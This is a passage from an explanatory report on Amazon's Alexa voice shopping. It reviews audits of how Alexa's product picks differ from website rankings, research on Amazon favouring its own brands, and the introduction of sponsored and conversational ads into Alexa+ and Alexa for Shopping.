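| "A top result" | 251 | 19% | about 48% | 26% |

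The researchers also asked 100 people familiar with shopping on Amazon what they understood by these phrases. Most were in their twenties and 72% were men. Of the 100, 62% thought "a top result" meant the first result. By that definition, Alexa's explanation was right for only 19% of the products it described this way. That standard is a little harsh, because "a top result" need not be the first. Another 33% thought it meant one of the first five, and by that definition Alexa was right nearly half the time.

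But 66 of these products did not appear on the first page of results, so they were not "a top result" in any ordinary sense. Alexa may have had a separate ranking for spoken requests, with these products near the top, but a customer who heard the phrase would not have known about it.

Amazon described its Choice products as "highly rated" and "well-priced". Respondents most often (33%) took "highly rated" to mean an average of at least four stars, and all of the products Alexa picked for being Amazon's Choice met that standard. Another 26% expected at least 4.5 stars, but only about 16% of the products had more than 4.5. Most respondents (61%) took "well-priced" to mean that a product was among the five cheapest on the page, but only 23% of the Amazon's Choice products were.

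Being among the cheapest results is a strange test of a good price, because a page of results for batteries may contain packs of two and packs of twelve, and the small packs will usually be the cheapest, although they are often poor value. On a page of 50 products, a random pick would be among the five cheapest 10% of the time, so 23% would be better than random. Amazon may have judged a product "well-priced" by comparing it with similar ones, or with its own earlier price. Still, customers who took "well-priced" to mean "cheap" were usually mistaken, and a spoken answer gave them no other prices to compare.

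These misunderstandings could have affected what people bought. In the same survey, 56% of respondents said they would be likely or very likely to buy a product that Alexa described as "Amazon's Choice", and 56% said the same about "a top result".

### Measuring the gap

Dash and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing the exposure a product got from Alexa with the exposure it would have got from its place on the website. The product that Alexa puts in the cart has an Alexa exposure of 1, and every other product has 0.

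For the website, the researchers imagined a shopper who reads down the list and has the same chance, *p*, of clicking on each product along the way. The first product gets the click with probability *p*. The second gets it with probability *p*(1 − *p*), because the shopper has to pass over the first one to reach it. The product in position *r* gets it with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1). The researchers then divided all of these by *p*, so that the top product has an exposure of 1 on the website too. The *exposure bias* of Alexa's pick is the difference between its two exposures:

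bias = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1)

They set *p* at 0.35, an industry estimate of the share of Amazon shoppers who click on the first product. If Alexa picks the product that the website ranks third, that product's desktop exposure is 0.65², or 0.42, so the bias is 0.58. The bias is 0 for a pick from first place, 0.35 from second and 0.88 from sixth.

The average score over all 1,000 queries was 0.52. It was 0.43 for picks explained as "Amazon's Choice", 0.68 for "a top result" and 0.74 for the remaining explanations. Because 32% of the picks were first on the website and scored 0, the others must have averaged about 0.76, which is between the scores for fourth and fifth place.

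Dividing by *p* makes the scores easy to read, but it hides the advantage that any single answer gives to one seller over all the rest. Without that step, the top product has an exposure of 0.35 on the website and 1 on the Echo, almost three times as much, and every product below it loses all its exposure. The top product's bias score is still 0 because Alexa picked the product that the website ranked first, and the score measures only how far Alexa strayed from the website's order.

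The researchers repeated the calculation with products ranked by price and then by customer rating. The bias was higher, at 0.87 for price and 0.79 for rating, which they took as further evidence of unfairness. This evidence is weak, because a shop that always offered the cheapest product would score 0 on price and serve many of its customers badly. Ranking by average rating also puts a product with five stars from three buyers ahead of one with 4.6 stars from 10,000.

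### Which product did people prefer?

All these scores use Amazon's desktop ranking, or a simple ordering by price or rating, as the standard for a good pick. The desktop ranking is also subject to commercial pressures, such as the profit tests that The Wall Street Journal reported. So when Alexa's picks departed from that ranking, they might have been better for customers.

Dash and colleagues tested this with the same 100 respondents. They took 30 queries for which Alexa's pick differed from the top desktop result, and showed each person both products for ten of those queries. The respondents saw each product's title, price, average rating and number of ratings, and said which product they would rather buy. They preferred the top desktop result in 732 of the 1,000 comparisons.

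For 22 of the 30 queries, more than 60% of respondents preferred the desktop product. Alexa's pick won by a similar margin for only two, and the other six had no clear winner. When the researchers asked why, many people mentioned a well-known brand. A high rating did not persuade them unless plenty of customers had contributed to it. When two products had the same rating or brand, they often chose the cheaper one.

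This is the strongest evidence that Alexa's picks were worse than the alternatives, and it allows a rough estimate of how often they were. Alexa and the website disagreed on 68% of requests. If the 73% applied to all of those, a shopper would have preferred the top desktop result for about half of all requests (0.68 × 0.73). If half of all shoppers also accept the first offer, as in the later battery experiment, about a quarter of requests would end with someone buying the product they liked less.

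The true figure was probably lower, because people who disliked a pick were the most likely to refuse it, and many real customers never bought anything by voice. The estimate also leaves out how much each buyer lost. Most of Alexa's picks had good ratings, and someone who gets the second-best of two decent phone chargers has not lost much.

The respondents also did not see delivery dates or return rates, both of which Amazon considered when awarding Amazon's Choice badges. A shopper could sensibly choose the more famous brand in a survey and still be happier with a product that arrives the next day and that few buyers send back.

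### How far the Indian results reach

The audit's choice of products is a bigger problem. Electronics and computer accessories made up 449 of the 1,000 queries, because the researchers started from what people typed into Amazon's website. People who shopped by voice mostly ordered household staples. A poor pick matters less for those, and returning customers would often have been offered whatever they bought last time. So the audit mostly tested Alexa on purchases that its customers tended to make elsewhere.

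All the data also came from one Prime account in India. Amazon's store there has its own sellers, prices and stock, and Dash and colleagues did not test whether Alexa matched the website more closely in the United States or Britain.

To check whether the mismatch was temporary, the researchers ran the 100 original keywords 14 times over two weeks. The top desktop result matched Alexa's pick 35% of the time, close to the 32% in the main test, and the average exposure bias was slightly lower, at 0.46. For more than 80% of these keywords, Alexa added at most three different products to the cart over the two weeks. Random changes in the search results can't explain such a consistent mismatch.

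### The burger press

Amazon's own researchers have given a reason to doubt that outsiders can tell a good pick from a bad one. In Amazon Science's *Why do customers buy seemingly irrelevant products?*, they compared human reviewers' judgments with what Alexa's customers did. For the request "buy burgers", the reviewers agreed that Angus burgers were relevant and that a press for making stuffed burgers was not. Customers who made that request occasionally bought the press but never bought the burgers.

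The researchers found that customers were more likely to accept these seemingly irrelevant products when they were popular across Amazon or cheaper than the relevant ones. Customers accepted them more often when shopping for toys and digital products than for groceries and beauty products. Acceptance was also higher for very short requests, which left room for exploration, and for very long ones, which were so hard to match exactly that customers settled for something close. An indirect connection to the request also made acceptance more likely, such as when the product was from the same brand or people had bought the two together before.

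They then took 1,500 queries, each paired with one relevant and one irrelevant product, and compared rules for choosing between them. Always offering the relevant product led to clearly fewer purchases than offering whichever sold better. When they trained models to predict relevance and purchases and blended the two, improving one worsened the other. They concluded that product search should take both into account.

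The 100 young shoppers in the Indian audit, much like Amazon's reviewers, were judging products they had not asked for and were not going to buy. They could be wrong about someone else's backpack, as the reviewers could be about burgers, because a pick that looks odd next to the query may still suit the person who asked.

But purchases are a poor guide to whether customers got what they wanted. If 1,000 people say "buy burgers", Alexa offers all of them the press, and five buy it, then the press has five sales and the burgers have none, even though the other 995 people heard a useless answer. A system trained to increase purchases would learn to offer the press again. Amazon Science acknowledges part of this problem, noting that customers may forgive an unsuitable result if it at least looks relevant.

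The battery experiments also cast doubt on purchases as a measure of satisfaction. Half or more of the participants took the first product they heard, even when the order was random. If Alexa's customers did the same, some of the purchases that Amazon counted as a sign of satisfaction happened because Alexa named the product first. Amazon was well placed to run an experiment that offered customers different products at random, which could separate the effect of being named first from satisfaction with the product.

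### Why a bad pick doesn't prove a bad motive

The audit doesn't explain why Alexa and the website disagreed. Amazon may have wanted safer products for customers who couldn't see a picture, or the software may have matched spoken phrases to the catalog less well than typed ones. The software may also have favored products that earned Amazon more. Any of these could have led Alexa to pick a product in sixth place.

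Some of the same researchers later discussed this problem in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), which looks at how Amazon chooses a seller for its Featured Offer. They had examined more than 70,000 contests for that spot in India, the United States, Germany and France. Amazon, or in India the merchants with special ties to it, won over 80% of the contests they took part in. That could be evidence of *self-preferencing*, where a platform ranks its own products or services above rivals' for reasons other than merit. But Amazon would also win most of the time if customers preferred to buy from it.

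The researchers looked for cases in which Amazon had won the Featured Offer without having the lowest price, and asked 200 people which seller they would choose. The respondents picked Amazon's offer 31% of the time, while Amazon had won the Featured Offer for the same products more than 80% of the time. The researchers described this only as a "potential pattern of self-preferencing".

In their Alexa audit, Dash and colleagues found that people often preferred a different product to the one Alexa picked, but the researchers did not examine who gained from Alexa's choice in those cases. They left the role of Amazon's private labels to later work.

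## Did Alexa favour Amazon's own brands?

In 2017 and 2018, a few people tested whether Alexa favoured Amazon's own brands, but none published a proper sample. Researchers have since studied Amazon's website much more carefully, with conflicting results.

### What Amazon gains from its own brands

A shop usually earns more on an own-brand product because it doesn't share the price with a brand owner. Suppose a shop buys a pack of famous batteries for $8 and sells it for $10, earning $2. It might instead pay a factory $4 for a similar pack, sell it under its own name for $7 and earn $3, while the customer saves $3. WRAL's *How Amazon Is Winning the Online Retail Game. Again*, a reprint of a 2018 New York Times article, explains that store brands can charge less because they don't pay for national marketing campaigns. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's in-house products brought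 it higher profit margins than competing listings.

On a web page, Amazon may give up advertising money when it promotes its own brand. ProPublica's *Amazon's New Competitive Advantage* cites an estimate that brands pay between 10% and 30% of sales for a sponsored slot. At that rate, the famous-brand batteries in the example would bring the shop $3 to $5 a pack, at least as much as its own-brand batteries. Amazon loses no advertising money when it offers its own product in a spoken answer that no advertiser would have paid for, so it has a clearer reason to do so there.

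A single spoken offer also makes favoritism easier to carry out and harder to notice, because the customer hears no rival product. By 2018 Amazon had roughly 100 private labels, few of which had "Amazon" in the name, so a customer offered Wag dog food might not have known that Amazon owned the brand.

Amazon probably had little to fear from customers who noticed any favouritism. Jürgensmeier and Skiera surveyed 300 British online shoppers for *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) and found that 78% already suspected Amazon of ranking the products it sold above the same products from other sellers. 37% said they would trust Amazon less if an investigation proved it, but only 15% said they would buy less from it.

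### Asking Alexa for batteries

In 2017 FoodNavigator-USA quoted an exchange between Alexa and Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University and founder of the research firm L2. Galloway said "Buy batteries", and Alexa replied that Amazon's Choice was Amazon Basics. This shows that Alexa could pick Amazon's brand, but not how often it did. The New York Times article said more generally that people who asked Alexa to "buy batteries" got AmazonBasics as their only option, but it did not mention how many times anyone had tried this, or from how many accounts.

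The consulting firm Bain tested more categories by ordering products through Echo devices, without naming a brand, on October 31, 2017 (Cheris, Rigby and Tager, 2017, *Dreaming of an Amazon Christmas?*). At the time, Alexa typically offered two products, one after the other. In categories where Amazon had a private label, Alexa recommended it 17% of the time, although private labels made up only about 2% of the units Amazon itself sold. Bain concluded that Amazon "clearly positions its own private labels favorably in voice shopping".

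The 17% and 2% figures cover different ranges of products, so the gap between them may overstate any favouritism. The 17% covers only categories in which Amazon had a private label, while the 2% covers everything Amazon sold itself, including goods for which it had no private label. If categories with private labels made up a fifth of those sales, for example, Amazon's brands would have had a 10% share within them.

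Bain's chart also counts a request if either the first or the second recommendation was a private label. If each recommendation had a hypothetical 10% chance of being an Amazon product, independent of the other, at least one would be Amazon's 19% of the time. In that case, an Alexa that ignored who owned the brand would have offered Amazon's products slightly more often than the real Alexa did.

The newsletter's figures for Amazon's website are a fairer comparison. Bain searched the site in more than two dozen popular categories with private labels and found that Amazon's brands made up 11% of first-page results on average. At least one of two products picked at random from those pages would be Amazon's about 20% of the time. The website may have shown too many of Amazon's own products, but these figures give little sign that Alexa favoured them more than the website did.

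Bain didn't publish the number of requests. If there were 100, chance alone could have moved the result by about seven percentage points in either direction. *By Embracing Amazon's Alexa* (Low, 2018), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, also quotes a person familiar with the algorithm, who said Alexa didn't always offer an Amazon product when one was available. This fits Bain's results, in which Alexa recommended other brands 83% of the time in the categories where it could have offered Amazon's.

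### Would a neutral rule pick the same products?

AmazonBasics batteries cost roughly 30% less than Energizer and Duracell, according to the New York Times, and within a few years they had nearly a third of the online market. Batteries are a vivid example but a poor test of favoritism, because a rule based on popularity, ratings, low price and fast shipping might well have chosen AmazonBasics whoever owned the brand.

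But a rule that ignores ownership can still favor Amazon's products if Amazon helps them meet the rule's conditions. Amazon's Vine program gives selected customers products in exchange for reviews. For the New York Times article, the review-checking site ReviewMeta looked at more than 1,600 products from ten of Amazon's private labels and found Vine reviews on about half.

Vine reviewers mostly gave ratings similar to other customers', but they gave Mama Bear diapers and baby products an average of 4.36 stars, compared with 3.82 from everyone else. Amazon's Choice seems to have required at least four stars, so a difference like that could decide whether a product qualified. Amazon said it did not try to influence what reviewers wrote. Other brands could also join Vine, but analysts put the cost at up to $5,000 per product.

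### Amazon's brands on its website

In *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021), Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues examined the related products that Amazon's Indian website suggests on each product page. They collected data on 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. Amazon's brands made up 1.5% of the backpacks and 0.3% of the batteries. For each product, they counted how many other pages recommended it, either in the organic list of items that customers "also viewed" or in the sponsored list.

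| Products | Average number of pages with an organic recommendation | Average number of pages with a sponsored recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

The researchers then used a regression to account for customer ratings, the number of ratings, the seller's rating and whether Amazon handled delivery. Their coefficients imply that an Amazon battery still got about 15 times as many sponsored recommendations and 2.6 times as many organic ones as a comparable battery from another brand. An Amazon backpack got about twice as many sponsored recommendations but 17% fewer organic ones, so Amazon was promoting backpacks that browsing customers were not especially looking for.

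The regression left out price, which matters when Amazon's batteries are much cheaper. Ads are also supposed to favor whoever pays for them, and the researchers could not see whether Amazon charged its own brands. Amazon told Congress that it sometimes used the space to promote its private labels and gave up the advertising fees. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) reports a similar pattern in search results from India. Over ten days of searches for 101 popular phrases, both Amazon and its competitor Flipkart promoted their own brands in sponsored results, and Amazon did so significantly more.

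In the United States, The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021) found that Amazon's brands and products sold only on Amazon made up 5.8% of the products in its sample but took first place in 19.5% of searches. Competing brands took first place about as often, but they made up 76.9% of the products. A product from Amazon's brands and exclusives was therefore about 13 times as likely to come first as one from a competing brand.

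Most of that advantage came from special placements. About 84% of the Amazon products in first place had the label "featured from our brands" and were marked as sponsored results in the page's source code, although shoppers saw no "sponsored" label. Without these placements, Amazon's products came first in about 3% of searches. Per product, that is still roughly twice the competing brands' rate, but much less than 13 times.

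Some of the remaining difference could be due to merit. As Jürgensmeier and Skiera point out, The Markup's count of first places does not account for price. But ratings can't explain every case. The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021) describes a vacuum cleaner from Noisz, a brand sold only on Amazon, that ranked above Bissell, Eureka and Hoover models with higher ratings and more reviews. A former employee also said that Amazon used to give its house brands an unearned place at the top when they launched, but had since stopped. Amazon denied favoring its brands in search results.

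### Comparing like with like

One way researchers can test whether Amazon favours its own products is to compare them with rivals that have the same price, rating and delivery speed. If Amazon's product still ranks higher, the reason may be that Amazon owns it. However, Amazon also has data that outsiders don't, such as how often customers return each product, and this data may justify the higher rank.

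Alternatively, researchers can compare how products sell after they are ranked. Suppose Amazon's trash bags and a rival's take turns in third place. If Amazon's sell fewer packs from that position, the ranking probably placed them higher than customer demand warranted. Researchers can use this method without knowing every reason behind the ranking, but they need sales data and some proof that the position caused the sales, and few people outside Amazon have either.

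*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used Amazon search results that a browser extension recorded from real shoppers. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products that matched them on the features the researchers could observe. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products got. If sponsorship moved a product up ten places, being an Amazon brand would move it up three to six.

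Jürgensmeier and Skiera found the opposite in Europe. They measured each product's visibility by adding up its positions across many search phrases, giving more weight to popular phrases and to positions that attract more clicks. After they accounted for price, quality and other features, Amazon Basics products were 46% less visible than close competitors in France, 48% less in Britain and nearly 50% less in Germany.

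They also followed products that Amazon and outside merchants took turns selling. Because the product stays the same, its quality can't explain a change in visibility. In seven of eight samples, they found no significant advantage when Amazon was the seller. In the eighth, which covered best sellers in France, the advantage was 4.9%. This is good evidence about Amazon as a seller, but it doesn't test Amazon's own brands, which no one else sells.

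The two teams may both be right, because they studied different countries and measured different things. A pack of batteries that comes first for "batteries" but rarely appears for other phrases would do well in a comparison of ranks but badly in a total across the whole shop. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also left out sponsored results, where the Indian study had found the largest advantage. The comparison of ranks is more relevant to Alexa, because a customer makes one request and hears the top product.

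### What shoppers chose without Amazon's brands

Even if Amazon ranks its own brands too high, shoppers may not be worse off. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay tested this by hiding those brands from some shoppers. They recruited frequent Amazon customers in the United States in 2023, and 1,549 of them completed the shopping tasks. Each participant chose six products from categories such as batteries and paper towels, and one in three received one of the products they chose.

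A browser extension removed Amazon's brands from search results for one group and removed the same number of products at random for another. A third group saw the normal site. Compared with the third group, people who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but about 31% fewer reviews. They did not search more or spend more time on other shopping sites.

The researchers then used these choices to model what shoppers wanted. They estimated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, by 5.5%. Moving the brands down to positions that matched their visible features also left shoppers slightly worse off, because some people liked those brands and benefited from finding them near the top. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team completed the research.

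That benefit may not carry over to a speaker. Unless it has data on customers' tastes, it has to offer the same product to people who like AmazonBasics and people who don't. In the experiment, participants on average valued an Amazon product at $1.75 less than a comparable $25 product from another brand, but at only $0.20 less when the product cost $10. Most voice purchases were cheap household staples, so the average customer would lose little from hearing Amazon's brand first, and could gain if Amazon's product was 30% cheaper. Competing brands could still lose many sales.

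### From the website to the speaker

Amazon's website rankings are a weak guide to what Alexa offered. In the 2022 audit by Dash and colleagues, Alexa's pick usually differed from the first organic result. According to Cheris and colleagues, when no product had the Amazon's Choice badge, Alexa recommended the first result that wasn't sponsored. Those spoken answers therefore probably had no direct equivalent of the "featured from our brands" placements, which gave Amazon's products most of their first places in The Markup's study.

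A prominent place on the website could still have influenced Alexa indirectly, because it brings a product more sales and reviews, which Amazon counted when it awarded the badge. Alexa could then have passed on an advantage that Amazon's brands had gained on the website, even if its own software ignored brand ownership. The 2021 Indian study described the risk of a similar loop, in which clicks and sales from sponsored recommendations later influence the organic ones.

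None of these studies tested Alexa+ or Alexa for Shopping, the assistant that Amazon made by combining Alexa+ and its Rufus chatbot in May 2026. The evidence shows that the older Alexa sometimes offered Amazon's brands, but not that it offered them more often than their price, ratings and popularity would justify.

The data for a better test may already exist. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* notes that whether Alexa's picks amounted to self-preferencing depends partly on who sold them. For their 1,000 Indian requests, the researchers recorded the title, price, ratings and seller of the products that Alexa put in the cart. They could count how many were Amazon's own brands and compare those with similar products that Alexa did not pick.

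## Can a brand pay to be in Alexa's answer?

Brands that Amazon doesn't own routinely pay for sponsored placements to try to reach the top of the results on its website. Bain's test suggested that the older Alexa mostly left these placements out of its shopping answers. In August 2025, Amazon began to mix paid products into the answers that Alexa+ gave on the Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen.

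### Ads around the answer

Before Alexa+, Amazon mostly sold advertising near Alexa's answers. Tom's Guide's *Obnoxious full-screen ads are making the Amazon Echo Show useless* reports that Echo Show owners used to find ads in shopping lists, in the "By the way" suggestions that Alexa adds to a reply, and occasionally between songs on Amazon Music. In March 2023, Amazon's advertising arm opened a format called "branded experiences with Alexa" to more advertisers (Amazon Ads, 2023). These resembled apps, and people found them through shows or music that carried ads. Someone who opened one could ask about the brand or buy its products, but people who just asked Alexa for batteries would not have come across it.

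Marketers wanted more than this. Sue Benson, who runs a marketing agency, said in Digiday's *Amazon launches Alexa+, and marketers want ads* that brands had an opportunity "thanks to the intimacy that Alexa affords".

Amazon had already announced a feature called "Customers Ask Alexa" in 2022 at Accelerate, its conference for sellers. If someone asked how to remove pet hair from a carpet, Alexa would normally give generic tips from the web. The new feature would let a brand write its own answer and link it to its Amazon storefront. Jess Weatherbed, who covered it for The Verge, presumed that brands would use these answers to recommend their own products.

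The brand supplies the words here instead of buying a position, so this isn't quite a sponsored placement, but it raises the same worry. A company that makes vacuum cleaners has no reason to mention that a damp rubber glove also picks up pet hair, even if that is the best advice for someone who has a glove but no vacuum cleaner.

Weatherbed also reported that voice interactions with Echo devices were already being used to target people with ads. This targeting affects which ads a person gets and can work without changing Alexa's answers. Customers can switch off "interest-based" ads on Alexa, according to Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices*, but they may still get ads that don't depend on their interests.

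Echo Show owners can't turn off the ads on the screen, but they can swipe past one or hide it for 30 days. According to Amazon Ads' *Alexa Home Screen*, full-screen ads rotate with the weather, recipes and news when the customer is more than four feet away. When the customer comes closer, the ad shrinks to a card.

Owners noticed many more of these ads in 2025. Tom's Guide relayed reports of full-screen ads between family photos, and some Reddit users said they saw ads next to the alarm clock. Engadget's *Don’t buy an Echo Show (you can have mine)* said the device had become "a billboard in my kitchen". Nobody in these accounts counted the ads, so it is hard to say how large the increase was.

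A paid product in a list of recommendations is harder to discount than a full-screen ad between two holiday photos, because the customer has just asked for recommendations. The full-screen ad is irritating, but it is easy to recognize.

### Paid products enter the conversation

By mid-2025 Amazon had a new assistant, Alexa+, to pay for and a devices business with a long record of losses. Alexa+ was free with Prime and cost other customers $20 a month. The Keyword's *Amazon explores bringing ads to Alexa+ AI assistant* reported that Amazon might allow AI-generated ads during voice conversations. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, hinted that the company might later offer other subscriptions, possibly including one without ads.

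The first test started soon afterwards. On August 15, Amazon Ads announced in *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025) that customers who asked Alexa+ for product recommendations would receive "a mix of organic and sponsored options". The sponsored options came from Sponsored Products, Amazon's standard ads for individual items. The test ran only on the Echo Show in the United States. Amazon added the results to advertisers' existing reports, so a brand may not have been able to tell which of its sales came through Alexa.

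In October Amazon did something similar for films and television. When a customer says "show me comedy movies", the Echo Show displays a sponsored tile from a partner channel on Prime Video beside the organic results, according to Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests entertainment content discovery through conversational AI* (2025). Fire TV viewers now take Alexa's top recommendation more often than they did with the old version, as Rijo reported, so a prominent place in its answers has probably become more valuable to advertisers.

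On May 13, 2026, Amazon brought these ads together with its website by merging Alexa+'s shopping features with Rufus, a shopping chatbot it had launched in 2024, to form Alexa for Shopping. Customers had to click an icon to use Rufus. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) explained that the new assistant appears by default, so a query typed into the search bar may bring up AI-generated comparisons or suggestions.

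PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, reported that the assistant was open to all American customers, with or without Prime. The assistant can compare products, show a year of price history and buy a product when its price drops. It also shares information with Alexa on other devices, so a customer who mentions a brand to a kitchen speaker may see it recommended in Amazon's app a few days later.

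Amazon set out the advertising that goes with all this on June 11, in Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). It listed four formats:

| Format | Where customers find it | What the advertiser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored ads in Alexa for Shopping | Conversations with the shopping assistant | A product or brand among the suggestions |
| Sponsored prompts | Search results and product pages | A suggested question that opens a conversation about its product or brand |
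| Alexa+ Conversational Ads | Echo speakers and other devices with Alexa, as audio or still images | A message or product within a conversation |
| Prime Video Sponsored Tiles | Some Echo Show devices | A film, show or channel beside the organic suggestions |

Most brands don't have to do anything to take part, because Amazon automatically enrolls advertisers with sponsored ads campaigns in Conversational Ads and makes existing campaigns eligible for Alexa for Shopping and for prompts. A camera company that set up a campaign for Amazon's website years ago could now have its camera appear in an Alexa conversation without having planned for it. Amazon therefore had a large supply of ads from the start and didn't have to persuade brands to try an unfamiliar format.

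Amazon explains the value of these ads with the example of a customer who tells Alexa they need the best lamp for their kid's room. It calls this "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment". The customer has described the product, the room and who will use it, which is far more than most people type into a search bar.

But the customer asked for the best lamp, and an advertiser pays for its lamp to appear whether or not it is the best. Amazon says its data make the ads relevant and useful. Most of them probably are, since an ad for a garden hose would earn little from this customer. However, hundreds of lamps would suit a child's room, and payment can still decide which of them the customer hears about.

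### From "show me mirrorless cameras" to the cart

In Amazon's example of Conversational Ads, a customer says "show me mirrorless cameras" to Alexa+ on a device with a screen, and a sponsored product appears in the results. The customer can ask for more information about any camera shown, then say "add it to my cart". Alexa can also complete the purchase, so the customer can order without visiting a product page.

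Amazon does not explain in its June statement how it chooses which camera to promote. Brands bid against one another to place ads on its website, and the same campaigns supply the ads on Alexa+, so bids very likely matter there too. Online ad auctions commonly weigh each bid against the chance that someone will click. Suppose one camera maker bids $2 a click and 3% of people click on its ad, while another bids $1 and 8% click. The first ad earns an average of 6 cents each time it appears and the second earns 8 cents, so the lower bidder wins. A rule like this favors ads that people click on, but it leaves out any camera whose maker doesn't bid.

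It is also unclear what counts as a click when the customer is talking to Alexa. Amazon could count a question about a sponsored camera's battery life, or it could charge only when the customer puts the camera in the cart.

Ads on the Echo Show's home screen have the word "Sponsored" at the bottom, and this camera probably has a similar label to show that someone paid for it to be there. But Amazon's help page covers the ads that rotate on the screen, not the results of a spoken request. Its June statement calls the camera "a sponsored product" without describing what the customer sees.

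Amazon gives even less detail about spoken ads. Conversational Ads come in audio as well as on screen, but Amazon doesn't explain in either document what Alexa+ says to identify one. Someone chopping onions across the kitchen could easily miss even a clear label on the screen. If that person asks about the sponsored camera, the spoken reply may sound just like a reply about any other camera.

TechRadar's *If Amazon wants to kill Alexa+ stone dead* explains why labeling ads in a spoken answer is awkward. If Alexa says which recommendation is paid for, listeners have good reason to choose another. If it warns only that some of its answers are sponsored, they can't trust any of them. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer warning, because it creates a problem for the customer rather than the advertiser.

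Amazon was stricter with developers of Alexa apps, requiring them to disclose their commission aloud with the offer. By that standard, Alexa+ would have to disclose the sponsorship aloud when it mentions the camera.

Twelve days after its June statement, Amazon went further by introducing "Alexa+ Agentic Ads", which let customers complete the whole purchase inside the ad. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) lists the first partners as the pizza chain Papa Johns and three musicians with concert tickets to sell. In Amazon's example, someone asks Alexa for dinner ideas on a Friday night and sees an ad for Papa Johns. Alexa remembers their favorite toppings from past conversations, asks if they want a large pepperoni pizza and places the order.

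The format was available only on the Echo Show at launch. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s New Conversational Display Ads Let Shoppers Chat With Alexa* notes that it was a beta with a closed list of partners and no public prices.

Charlotte Maines, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa's content and advertising, said these ads "close the gap between intent and action". That saves some effort for a customer who wants pepperoni pizza from Papa Johns, but the gap is also when people check another restaurant's prices or remember that they have food at home. The pizza example is also a little troubling because the customer had asked for ideas, and Alexa used information about their tastes to sell them the advertiser's product.

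### Paying for the question

A sponsored prompt is a paid suggested question on Amazon that opens a conversation about the advertiser's product. On a tent's page, for example, a shopper might see a question about how well the tent copes with heavy rain. Clicking the question opens Alexa for Shopping, which answers and invites the shopper to ask more.

Amazon's software produces the prompts. According to EcomCrew, Alexa draws its responses from the text on the product page, the brand's store on Amazon and customer reviews. PPC Land's *Amazon launches free AI prompts for sponsored ad campaigns* reported that Amazon called the prompts a "virtual product expert" that brings up details before shoppers think to ask. Amazon enrolled existing campaigns automatically, and advertisers could review and manage their prompts once it added reporting.

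The prompts were free until March 25, 2026, when Amazon began charging for each click. A brand that had never asked for prompts could therefore start paying for them unless someone had turned them off.

According to Amazon Ads, almost a fifth of the people who engage with a prompt keep talking about the brand afterwards. If a brand paid $1.50 a click for 1,000 clicks, it would spend $1,500 and about 200 people would keep talking about its products, which is around $7.50 per conversation. The other 800 or so would stop after the first answer, perhaps because they had learned what they wanted to know or realized they had clicked on an ad.

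The company also says that adding prompts to a Sponsored Brands ad, which promotes a brand instead of a single item, increases conversions by 6%. If conversions means orders, that is six more for every 100. The size of the increase is believable, but Amazon doesn't describe the comparison behind it. If it added prompts mainly to ads for which it had plenty of product information, those ads might have done better even without prompts.

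Prompts differ from ordinary ads because the advertiser benefits from the choice of question as well as the answer. A prompt such as "Is it waterproof?" is useful to someone buying a tent, and the answer may be accurate. Without the prompt, the shopper might have asked whether a cheaper tent was just as good. Amazon's software could answer that question too, but the maker of the more expensive tent would have little reason to pay for clicks on it.

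In June 2026 Amazon began putting conversational prompts into display ads on other companies' websites, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web* (2026). People can now start one of these conversations without going to Amazon to shop.

Amazon plans to give brands more control over Alexa's answers starting in January 2027. *Amazon запускает новый рекламный формат* (2026), an article on the Russian advertising news site Sostav, describes a format called Branded Conversations, which will start in the United States. A brand will be able to tell Amazon how its product differs from competitors', what needs it meets and what goes well with it. Alexa will combine this with information from the product page and the brand's store when it answers a shopper's question.

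This is close to what Amazon announced as Customers Ask Alexa, except that Amazon now treats it as advertising. The answers will carry an ad label and show shoppers that the brand supplied some of the information. The brand will get figures on clicks, purchases and the return on its spending.

The label is an improvement on letting a brand influence an answer without the shopper knowing. It will help less if shoppers can't tell which sentences came from the brand. A claim that a face cream suits dry skin might come from 4,000 reviews or from the company that makes it, and these deserve very different amounts of trust.

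### Do ads decide what the assistant recommends?

None of this proves that money determines most of what Alexa for Shopping recommends. It also gives organic recommendations, and one of the first large studies of its picks suggests that they overlap surprisingly little with ordinary search results.

Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports on 12,810 recommendations that Autopilotbrand.com collected from Amazon's AI assistant in May and June 2026. The company asked the assistant 1,963 questions, such as "what is the best queen mattress?" Each question asked for the best product of some kind and named no brand. The company then compared the assistant's picks with Amazon's results for the matching plain search, such as "queen mattress".

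The assistant did more than read out the search results. Of its picks, 63.9% were outside the first ten organic results, and 40.9% did not appear on the visible results page. It made between six and seven recommendations per question on average, so in most cases it could have taken all of them from the top ten.

Only 14.3% of the picks had a sponsored listing on the matching search page, and 83% of those also had an organic position there. The rest, about 310 products or 2.4% of all the picks, were on the search page only because someone had paid. Marketplace Pulse concludes that a product's standing on the search page does not get it into the assistant's answer.

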